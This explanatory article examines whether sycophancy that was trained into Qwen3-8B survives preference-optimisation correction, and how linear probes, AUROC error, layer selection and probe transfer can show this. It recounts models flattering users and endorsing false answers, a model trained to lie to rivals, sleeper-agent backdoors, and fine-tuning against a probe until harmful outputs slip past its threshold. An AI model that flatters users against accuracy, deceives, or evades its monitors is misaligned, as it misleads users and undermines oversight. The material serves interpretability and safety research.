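# Do Fine-Tuned Behaviours Persist in Hidden States After Preference Optimisation? Evidence from Linear Probes

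## The question and the training steps behind it

Language models sometimes acquire habits that their developers do not want. Developers usually respond with more training, in which they collect pairs of responses, one good and one bad, and adjust the model until it favours the good one. Then they test its answers to see whether the habit has gone. These tests cover only what the model writes, so some researchers also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt. They use the probe to check whether a model that now behaves well still retains some form of the old behaviour internally.

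A 2026 blog post, *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, starts with a user asking Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about eight billion parameters, for the scientific name of the tube that connects the mouth with the stomach. The user tentatively suggests the pharynx, but the right answer is the oesophagus. The post's author, an independent researcher with the GitHub name JNK234, had trained the model to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. The model confirmed the pharynx and called the user's knowledge "truly impressive". The researcher then retrained it on pairs of honest and sycophantic responses, and it stopped doing this on most questions. It still failed on some. In the next post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, the retrained model congratulates a user who believes that Gaborone, the capital of Botswana,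 is the capital of Namibia. The overall sycophancy score had fallen almost to its original level, but a probe built on the sycophantic version still picked up a signal in the retrained one.

The series is the most direct evidence of what the second round of training had done to the model. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one person who studied one behaviour in one model and published the results on a personal blog.

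The experiment uses three versions of Qwen3-8B. The base model is Qwen3-8B as released. The induced model is the base model after training that added the unwanted behaviour, and the corrected model is the induced model after further training meant to remove that behaviour. "Base" means only "before the induction", since Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3-8B as a chat model, and it already agreed with mistaken users some of the time.

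### Layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment based on that token and the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the list. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

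A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. They change only in training, whereas its hidden states change with every prompt.

Probing studies often use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and those before it, so the last position is the only one in the prompt with access to the whole question. Its hidden state is also computed before the model starts its answer. If the hidden states at this position differ systematically between prompts that the model answers with flattery and prompts that it does not, then they encode something about the model's coming behaviour, or at least about the kind of prompt that brings it on. A linear probe detects such a difference by computing a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which is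 why researchers refer to a "sycophancy direction".

### Training a behaviour in and out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses to prompts by raising the probability it gives to each token of those responses. To induce sycophancy, the researcher used 3,236 sycophantic answers that Qwen3-8B had itself generated.

Adjusting all eight billion weights takes a lot of computing power, so the researcher used low-rank adapters (LoRA). This method freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added beside them, which in this case make up about 0.6 per cent of the model's parameters. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) scale adapters down to get models between the tuned version and the original. Scaling an adapter to zero restores the original model.

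To correct the model, the researcher merged the sycophantic adapter into the model's weights and then trained a new adapter on top. The corrected model therefore consists of the base weights, plus the change that made the model sycophantic, plus a further change that made it more honest. This procedure does not remove the sycophantic change. The new adapter might cancel it or only work around it.

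The researcher trained the new adapter through preference optimisation, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which the model should favour. Reusing the sycophantic examples and matching each with an honest answer produced 3,074 pairs. Unlike an SFT example, which only gives the model a response to copy, a pair also includes one to move away from, and training widens the gap between the two. The pharynx experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures that gap against a frozen reference model, in this case a copy of the induced model.

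Researchers plant a behaviour before removing it so that they know the starting point. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when a behaviour arises by itself, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding variables are hard to control. When researchers plant the behaviour, they have its training data and a version of the model that was never trained to show it. A model with a planted behaviour is called a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes the planted behaviour as a simplified proxy for undesired behaviours that emerge naturally.

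Deliberately fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic makes the experiment less realistic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 model organisms and finds that training on a single narrow behaviour leaves traces that appear even on seemingly unrelated text and completely overpower those of ordinary chat training. A probe that finds remnants in such a model may be detecting something that was never as plain in a naturally sycophantic model.

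The distortion also varies with the training method. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 organisms by seven methods, matched them for how often they showed the behaviour, and still found that interpretability tools worked much better on some than on others. Training that damages a model's general abilities can also make the planted behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined two published suites and found that a tool that translates hidden states into words recovered the behaviour more readily from organisms that had kept those abilities. The pharynx experiment is also artificial because the researcher made the correction data out of the induction data, and a developer facing a natural behaviour would not have that option.

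### Four possible outcomes

The SFT and DPO losses both depend on the probabilities a model gives to text. Neither loss directly rewards or penalises anything in the hidden states, so any internal arrangement that produces the right responses will do. At least four arrangements are consistent with a model that has stopped flattering its users.

The correction may have erased the encoding, though an encoding can take a long time to disappear. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the dropped rules, but their hidden states continued to represent those rules as before for orders of magnitude more training steps. The eventual decay seems to have come from accumulated noise in the weight updates,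 not from the training objective.

A model trained on English and French, and then on English alone, showed the same pattern. French disappeared from its output well within the first hundred steps. The model recovered French immediately if Luo and colleagues reintroduced it before the encoding had decayed, but relearned it much less well if they waited longer. These models lost pretrained abilities through SFT, so I would not assume the step counts apply to a planted behaviour and a DPO run, though the behaviour could well disappear from the output before its encoding decays there too.

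For a long time before the encoding decays, it remains intact but no longer drives the output. The clearest case under DPO comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a small and now old model, to avoid toxic language. The internal vectors that promote toxic words barely changed. Instead, the model learned a small shift, spread over many layers, that kept its hidden states from activating those vectors. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the vectors easier to activate, the toxicity returned to its old level.

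The correction may instead have re-encoded the behaviour along other directions, where an old probe would not detect it. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, the third post in the Qwen3-8B series, gives an example from IPO, a preference method with a different loss. The induced model's probe failed on the corrected model, but a new probe did well there. The second post had made a similar claim for SimPO, a method without a reference model. When the researcher reran all the probes for *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the IPO result held, but the old probe worked moderately well on the SimPO model. The same post describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on which even a new probe scored close to chance. The behaviour could have been erased, or its encoding may have become non-linear, which a linear probe cannot detect.

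The remaining possibility is that the base model already contained most of the encoding and the induction only strengthened it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B before and after its chat training. In the chat version, two groups of attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) contribute to sycophantic agreement. Seven of ten heads in one group and nine of ten in the other already had the same role before chat training. Chat training mainly amplified the heads that carry a stated opinion.

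How far this applies depends on what one means by sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) recounts several ways researchers have measured it, including agreement with a user's stated views and changes of answer under challenge. These two behaviours seem to arise at different stages of training. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), pretrained models already give weight to claims in the prompt but largely keep their answer when a user merely pushes back, and they learn to give way to such pushback in post-training. Even the behaviour captured by a single measure may be encoded in more than one way. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for factual sycophancy and for opinion sycophancy worked almost interchangeably in Gemma-3-12B but much less so in Llama-3.1-8B.

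Three tests help distinguish the outcomes. Researchers can train a probe on the induced model's hidden states and apply it unchanged to the corrected model (a transferred probe), or train a new probe on the corrected model's hidden states (a fresh probe). They can also train the corrected model on the unwanted behaviour again and count the steps until the behaviour returns (a relearning test). Each test needs the base model for comparison.

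| State of the encoding after correction | Transferred probe | Fresh probe | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | No better than on the base model | No better than the base model's own probe | About as slow as in the base model |
| Intact, but no longer driving the output | Clearly better than on the base model | Clearly better than the base model's own probe | Faster than in the base model |
| Re-encoded along other directions | Near chance | Still well above chance | Probably faster than in the base model, but no firm prediction |
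| Largely there before induction | Above chance, and about equal on the base model | Above chance, and about equal to the base model's own probe | About the same as in the base model |

Real models may well show a mixture. The comparison with the base model matters most, because without it an encoding that predates the induction looks the same as one that survived the correction. In the pharynx experiment, the transferred probe scored 0.677 on the corrected model and 0.611 on the base model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By subtraction, more than half of the signal above chance was there before anyone trained the model to flatter, and only the 0.066 excess over the base model counts as persistence of the induced behaviour.

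### Decodable, used, and likely to return

A successful probe supports only the claim that information about the behaviour is decodable from the hidden states. The claims that the model uses this information when it answers and that the behaviour will come back each need separate evidence.

Information about a behaviour can be decodable from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it to produce that behaviour. A model that is about to correct the user on the pharynx has to represent both that the user proposed the pharynx and that the proposal is wrong. In *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a later post in the series, the corrected model that behaved least sycophantically also had the hidden states that most sharply separated sycophantic from honest responses. If that model uses the distinction, it may do so to produce honest responses.

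To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) first uses probes to locate the signal, then uses steering (pushing the model's internal values along the probe's direction) to measure whether behaviour changes. A failed intervention is only weak evidence that the model does not use the information. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, because the effect faded within a few layers, but steering across a range of layers did affect the output. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) does not intervene, so its results cannot distinguish toxicity that was removed from toxicity that the model still represents but does not express.

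Whether the behaviour will return depends on what happens to the model next. In the first post's relearning test, the corrected model became sycophantic again within five training steps, while the base model needed at least fifty to reach the same level. This is good evidence that training on flattering answers would quickly bring the behaviour back, but weaker evidence that ordinary use would. It also doesn't show that the decodable signal causes the return. The corrected model's weights still include the original sycophantic change, and a few steps might be enough to undo the newer adapter's effect, regardless of what a probe can decode. Sycophancy can also develop without any leftover encoding, as it did in the base model after enough training.

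## How a linear probe reads a behaviour from hidden states

A probe experiment starts with a set of prompts. For *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, JNK234 used 500 questions in which the user states something false, so the model must either correct the user or give in. The researcher saves the hidden state of the prompt's last token after each of the model's 36 layers. The model then answers, and a judge (usually another language model in such studies) labels the prompt 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 if it is honest. Because the label depends on the model's own answer, the same prompt can be labelled 1 for the induced model and 0 for the corrected model.

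A probe on the last prompt token has no access to the answer, so the task is easier for probes that use later tokens. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B. However, the sycophantic and honest conversations in the paper's example are identical up to the model's final reply. A probe could distinguish them only after the reply had begun, and by then the model may already have written that the user is "absolutely correct".

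### Fitting the probe

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the probe's 4,096 weights, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer will be sycophantic. Fitting adjusts w and b so that p is high for prompts labelled 1 and low for prompts labelled 0. Each layer has its own probe, so there are 36 probes per model.

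A probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit 500 training prompts perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its performance on other prompts is informative. Researchers therefore often use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the prompts into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. They also usually penalise large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the training data.

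Related prompts have to stay together when the data is divided into training and test sets. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Both sentences of a pair went into the same set, because splitting them would leak their shared topic into the test. A sycophancy study needs the same rule for different versions of one question. JNK234's post doesn't report how the prompts were divided or how many sycophantic answers each model gave, and both affect how far one can trust its scores.

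### AUROC and its sampling error

Suppose a probe gives three sycophantic cases the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest cases the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sycophantic case with an honest one. The sycophantic case with 0.9 scores higher than all three honest cases, and those with 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The probe therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

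The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for a positive classification changes. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this area equals the share of correctly ranked pairs, with a tie counting as half.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. This helps when a researcher applies a probe to another model, where all the scores may shift together. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. For example, Vicidomini fitted a direction on affirmative statements in a small Qwen model. It reached an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, which means that it still separated the negated statements but with the sign reversed.

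A different sample of prompts would give a somewhat different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, where A is the AUROC, P the number of positive cases and N the number of negative cases:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

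If a probe has an AUROC of 0.65 on 250 sycophantic and 250 honest answers, then Q₁ is 0.481, Q₂ is 0.512 and A² is 0.4225. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.23, 14.69 and 22.32, which add up to 37.23. Dividing by 250 × 250 = 62,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.024, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.70.

Corrected models seldom flatter, so they rarely produce such an even split. With 75 sycophantic answers and 425 honest ones, the standard error rises to 0.037 even though the total is still 500.

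Differences between models are even less certain. The transferred probe scored 0.066 higher on the pharynx model than on the base model. If both scores came from single layers with 250 cases of each kind and their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.035, putting it 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 652 positives and 652 negatives per test for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a score of 0.70 from one of 0.75.

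Those calculations are for tests on separate cases, but two versions of a model usually answer the same prompts. Sharing cases tends to make the estimated difference between two AUROCs more precise. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provides a correction for two diagnostic tests on the same patients. It does not carry over directly because each patient has the same diagnosis in both tests, while a prompt can have different labels for two models. A better approach is to draw random samples from the list of prompts, recompute both AUROCs on each sample, and measure how much their difference varies.

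### Choosing the best of 36 layers

With 36 probes per model, some layer will score above 0.5 by luck. An uninformative probe's score on 250 cases of each kind has a standard error of 0.026, so the best of 36 such probes would average about 0.55 if their scores were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their scores are correlated and the inflation in a real model should be smaller.

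Choosing the best layer can still inflate a probe's score substantially in small studies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested whether probes could predict if a model's answers to medical questions were correct. With shuffled labels, the average score over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached 0.622 for one model and style of question.

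A permutation test with a maximum statistic corrects for this. The researcher shuffles the labels among the prompts, refits the probes for all 36 layers with the same shuffled labels, and writes down only the highest held-out AUROC. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best layer gets when there is nothing to find. The corrected p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose maximum is at least the observed maximum) / (1 + number of shuffles)

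Brain researchers have used this method for decades because they test every point of an image and so face the same problem on a larger scale. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains that the method works because a set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when its largest statistic crosses the threshold. Using the same shuffle for every layer also preserves the similarity between layers, so the correction is no stricter than necessary.

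Vicidomini applied the test to 45 pairs of well-known facts and 29 layers. Across 200 shuffles, the best layer's score averaged 0.588, and one shuffle in twenty produced a maximum above roughly 0.664, so a real best-layer score of 0.65 would have been weak evidence. The real score was 0.938. No shuffle matched it, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value 200 shuffles can give. In JNK234's post, the corrected p-values for the transferred probe are 0.005 on all four target models, which suggests that they are also the lowest values the test could give. They are evidence that each model has some signal, but they can't be used to rank the models.

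The test also cannot establish that one model's best layer scores higher than another's. JNK234 emphasises that the best-behaved corrected model peaked at 0.877, against 0.853 for the induced model. Even if the labels were split evenly, that difference of 0.024 is only about one standard error, assuming the two scores are independent. Establishing that correction sharpened the distinction would therefore take more data, but the scores do show that the distinction was still easy to decode after correction.

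Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing the layer on data not used for the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer by cross-validation on the training set. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) checks how much the choice matters by selecting the best layer on one held-out split and scoring it on another. The layer used throughout the paper came within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer for every model and concept. But those AUROCs were mostly around 0.96, and picking a layer that scores well by chance matters far more when scores are around 0.65.

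### What else a probe could be using

Shuffled labels also serve as a basic control. If a probe scores well above 0.5 on them, the procedure has a fault, such as a leak between training and test prompts. JNK234's shuffled probes averaged 0.523, which is reassuringly close to 0.5.

Shuffling breaks every link between prompts and labels, including links through wording, so a probe that relied entirely on the wording of the questions would also drop to chance. The medical study concludes from its shuffled scores that its probe detects correctness and not spurious structure, but those scores can't rule out reliance on wording.

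Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a control for memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which tag goes with each word. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

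| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but could memorise almost any tagging, so its accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one of the main arguments for linear probes.

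*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation. This limits what we can infer from the exact size of the selectivity, but the table still shows how much a flexible probe can memorise.

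Each sycophancy label applies to a whole prompt, so a control task has to randomise something that several prompts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how this could work. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Success depends partly on a state's position in the chain, so one control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the within-position control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position alone does not explain their performance. A sycophancy study could use question templates or topics in place of positions.

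Another check is to train the probe on a randomly initialised model, which has the same layers as the real model but is untrained, so it cannot represent a concept like harm or flattery. It still turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can use those differences. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer.

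Maruyama and Pace found a similar effect for harmfulness. They studied 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. Harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. Maruyama and Pace used the direction from the average hidden state of the harmless prompts to that of the harmful ones, rather than fitting a logistic regression. This direction already separated the two sets of prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including the one near random initialisation.

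The likely explanation is that single words distinguished the classes. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. In another test, the harmless prompts had the same structure as harmful ones but benign content, and the random model scored between about 0.5 and 0.7. Paraphrasing those harmless prompts raised early scores again, apparently because the classes then differed in sentence structure.

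The study also shows why one shuffle of the labels is not enough. Twenty shuffles averaged 0.512, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints, where a chance imbalance in the labels could correlate with real structure in the hidden states. The evidence is informal, since the work comes from a mentoring programme and LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text. Still, the main result agrees with what Hewitt and Liang found in their untrained network.

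The sycophancy probe is less exposed to this problem, because its positive and negative cases come from one set of prompts and are separated only by how the model responded. The wording of the prompts could still help the probe, though. If a model gives in more often on obscure geography than on basic biology, a probe can score well by recognising geography. A text-only classifier, which uses word counts or prompt length and no hidden states, measures how well such cues predict the response on their own. The probe's AUROC is evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline. JNK234 reports no such baseline and concedes that the transferred probe might be exploiting features of the prompts.

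Researchers can also make an obvious cue unreliable by changing the prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a conversation was a test or ordinary use. They then used 5,733 prompts in which a benchmark-like format no longer reliably indicated a test. The AUROC of Gemma-2-9B's judgements fell from 0.676 to 0.508, near chance, so the model had mostly been recognising the format. The study measured stated judgements, not probe scores, but a probe trained on the original conversations could use the same shortcut.

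### What the label captures

A probe that passes all these controls may still detect something other than sycophancy, because it detects whatever distinguishes its positive cases from its negative ones. The induced model agreed that the tube was the pharynx and also praised the user's knowledge, and a judge could call the answer sycophantic for either reason.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) wrote arithmetic and factual examples in which the user's claim was either right or wrong and the reply either did or did not contain praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because a model that cannot answer a question may agree with a wrong claim by mistake. For each behaviour, they computed a direction from the difference between average hidden states. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity,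 which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and in the middle layers the directions separated the two behaviours with AUROCs above 0.97. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 to both agreement directions at every layer. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the largest effect on the other behaviours averaged about 1 point. The hidden states came from text that already included the reply, so the high AUROCs do not show that a probe could predict these behaviours equally well before the model answers.

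All of JNK234's 500 prompts contain a false claim, so any agreement with the user on these prompts is sycophantic. A probe could therefore score well by detecting agreement in general. The induced model's best probe was at layer 3, which is early enough to raise this suspicion, although layer numbers do not correspond exactly across models. Testing the probe on prompts in which the user is right would help distinguish agreement from sycophancy. High scores when the model agrees with a correct claim would show that the probe detects agreement, while high scores only for agreement with false claims would strengthen the case that it detects sycophancy.

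A correction might stop the model from endorsing false claims but not from giving compliments, or the reverse. A single AUROC for "sycophancy" would mix these outcomes, so a test for persistence needs separate labels for the two behaviours.

### Removing a direction and fitting again

A successful probe provides one direction that separates the cases, but others may do so as well. To find out, researchers remove the first direction from every hidden state and fit a new probe on what remains. If u is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

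h′ = h − (u · h)u = (I − uuᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix. The formula measures how far h extends along u and subtracts exactly that much. All the hidden states then have the same value along u, namely zero, and the old probe can no longer tell them apart. If a new probe also fails, the linearly decodable information lay along one direction. If it succeeds, other directions carry the information too.

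The refitting is essential. Vennemeyer and colleagues removed whole groups of directions with a similar formula but scored the result with the original directions. When they removed the directions for sycophantic agreement, its AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, which is almost guaranteed when the scoring uses the same directions that were removed. The informative result was that the other behaviours remained detectable in the later layers.

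JNK234 refitted the probe after removing the direction. On the induced model, the new probe scored 0.869, compared with 0.853 before the removal. Removing a direction cannot add information, so the rise of 0.016 gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. On the best-behaved corrected model, the score fell from 0.877 to 0.713. Measured from 0.5, the score of an uninformative probe, the new probe recovered only 56 per cent of the original signal. The post gives 81 per cent because it measures from 0. The information in this model was therefore more concentrated than the post's percentage suggests, though still not confined to one direction.

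A probe fitted on a few hundred prompts finds its direction only approximately, so removing it can leave part of the underlying direction behind. A new probe can therefore score highly after one removal even if the model stores only one copy of the information. Repeating the removal until new probes score no better than chance gives a better estimate of how many directions are involved.

The procedure also does not show which of these directions, if any, the model uses, because JNK234 altered only saved copies of the hidden states and never ran the model with the direction removed.

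## What a probe shows when it is moved to another model

A fresh probe can show that a corrected model still separates the prompts that bring on flattery from those that do not. It can't show that the model separates them in the same way as the induced model did. To test that, researchers use a transferred probe. For a prompt x, it computes

s(x) = w_I · h_C(x) + b_I

Here w_I and b_I are the weights and constant from the induced model, and h_C(x) is the corrected model's hidden state at the same layer and token position. The researchers then calculate the AUROC of these scores against a set of labels.

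The test only makes sense for related models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites earlier Anthropic work on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that exposed one sleeper agent also worked on others built from the same base model, but not on those built from a different one.

The result also depends on how the hidden states are standardised. Researchers often standardise them before fitting a probe by subtracting each number's average and dividing by its standard deviation. When Tsatsos moves a probe to another model, it still uses the original model's averages and standard deviations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, standardises each model by its own statistics. This cancels any shift that affects all prompts equally, so the test concerns only the direction that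 separates the classes.

### Shift, inversion and rotation

A transferred probe can give very different scores even when the hidden states contain the same information. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state had only two numbers, and the induced model answered prompts A and B with flattery and prompts C and D honestly. Its probe has the weights (1, 0) and a constant of 0, so the score is the first number, and a score above zero predicts flattery. The table compares the induced model with three imaginary corrected models.

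| | Induced model | Shifted | Sign flipped | Moved to the other axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flattery) | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| B (flattery) | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C (honest) | (−1, 1) | (−4, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| D (honest) | (−2, 0) | (−5, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| AUROC, transferred probe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC, fresh probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the shifted model, the first number is lower by 3 on every prompt. The order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1. But all four scores are now negative, so the probe flags nothing at the old threshold. Moving the threshold to −3 would fully restore the probe's accuracy.

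In the model with the flipped sign, the old probe ranks both honest cases above both sycophantic ones, so its AUROC is 0. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights raises the AUROC to 1, so the information is intact.

When the information moves to the other axis, the old probe gives A and C a score of 1 and B and D a score of 0. It ranks one of the four pairs correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties the other two, so its AUROC is 0.5. A fresh probe with the weights (0, 1) separates the cases perfectly. The old probe's AUROC would also be 0.5 if the correction had erased the distinction altogether, so a fresh probe is needed to tell the two outcomes apart.

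Each of these changes has a counterpart in real models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model against a fixed probe, and the harmful and benign completions shifted together until the harmful ones fell on the safe side of the threshold.

Thresholds can also drift when nobody trains against the probe. Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, then applied them to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning those bases on a stronger model's output. On a new set of prompts, the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but the share of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts that the probes flagged went from 29–42 per cent on the base models to 38–68 per cent on the reasoning models. A developer using a transferred probe as an alarm would have to set its threshold again, even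 if its AUROC had hardly changed.

Laubrock trained probes on two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", then tested them on negated statements. Performance was measured by d′, the distance between the two classes divided by their spread, which converts to AUROC as Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before post-training, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43 (AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16). After supervised fine-tuning, probes fitted in the same way on the new checkpoints tended to score the true ones higher, with d′ values of +0.69 and +3.05 (AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98). Probes fitted on the negated statements themselves decoded their truth perfectly both before and after, so what training had changed was how the truth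 direction learned from simple statements related to negation.

### Why a working probe can invert

The inverted probes in Laubrock's study had probably learned whether a city and a country belong together. This matches truth for simple statements, so the probes could not have learned the difference from their training data, but it is the opposite of truth for negated statements.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built an experiment around this ambiguity. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it gave a false answer on every rival trial tested. A probe fitted to decode the secret bit on ally trials then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs.

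On every ally trial, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe fitted to those trials cannot separate the truth from the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites and their AUROCs must add up to 1, so a score of 0.006 for the truth is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, they decoded the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

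The prompt states the bit outright, so the probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the input. The result therefore does not mean that the model had a belief about the truth and chose to suppress it. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The experiment does show that a truth probe's score can fall almost to zero while the truth remains easy to decode.

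A sycophancy probe can have the same problem. If the induced model flatters mostly when users sound confident, its probe may learn to detect confidence. A correction might then make the model especially firm with confident users, while it still occasionally gives in to hesitant ones. The old probe would score below 0.5 at predicting the remaining flattery, even if the hidden states had not changed.

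Even when probes are refitted, a difference between their scores can come from the fitting and not from any loss of information. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each wording scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference wording and then frozen scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

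A frozen probe can also mislead. When the model had to work out the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, a frozen probe's score fell to 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes.

Even together, the scores of a fixed probe and a refitted probe may not show what changed in the model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding task. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted on the base model and then kept fixed, and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint. The fixed probe had clearly become less suited to the later checkpoints, but the paper cautions that the gap between the two scores does not show how much of the change was rotation and how much was loss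 of information.

### Whose behaviour supplies the labels

Researchers must choose what the scores should predict, because the formula for s(x) does not specify it. They can label each prompt by how the corrected model responds to it or by how the induced model responded, and they answer a different question in each case.

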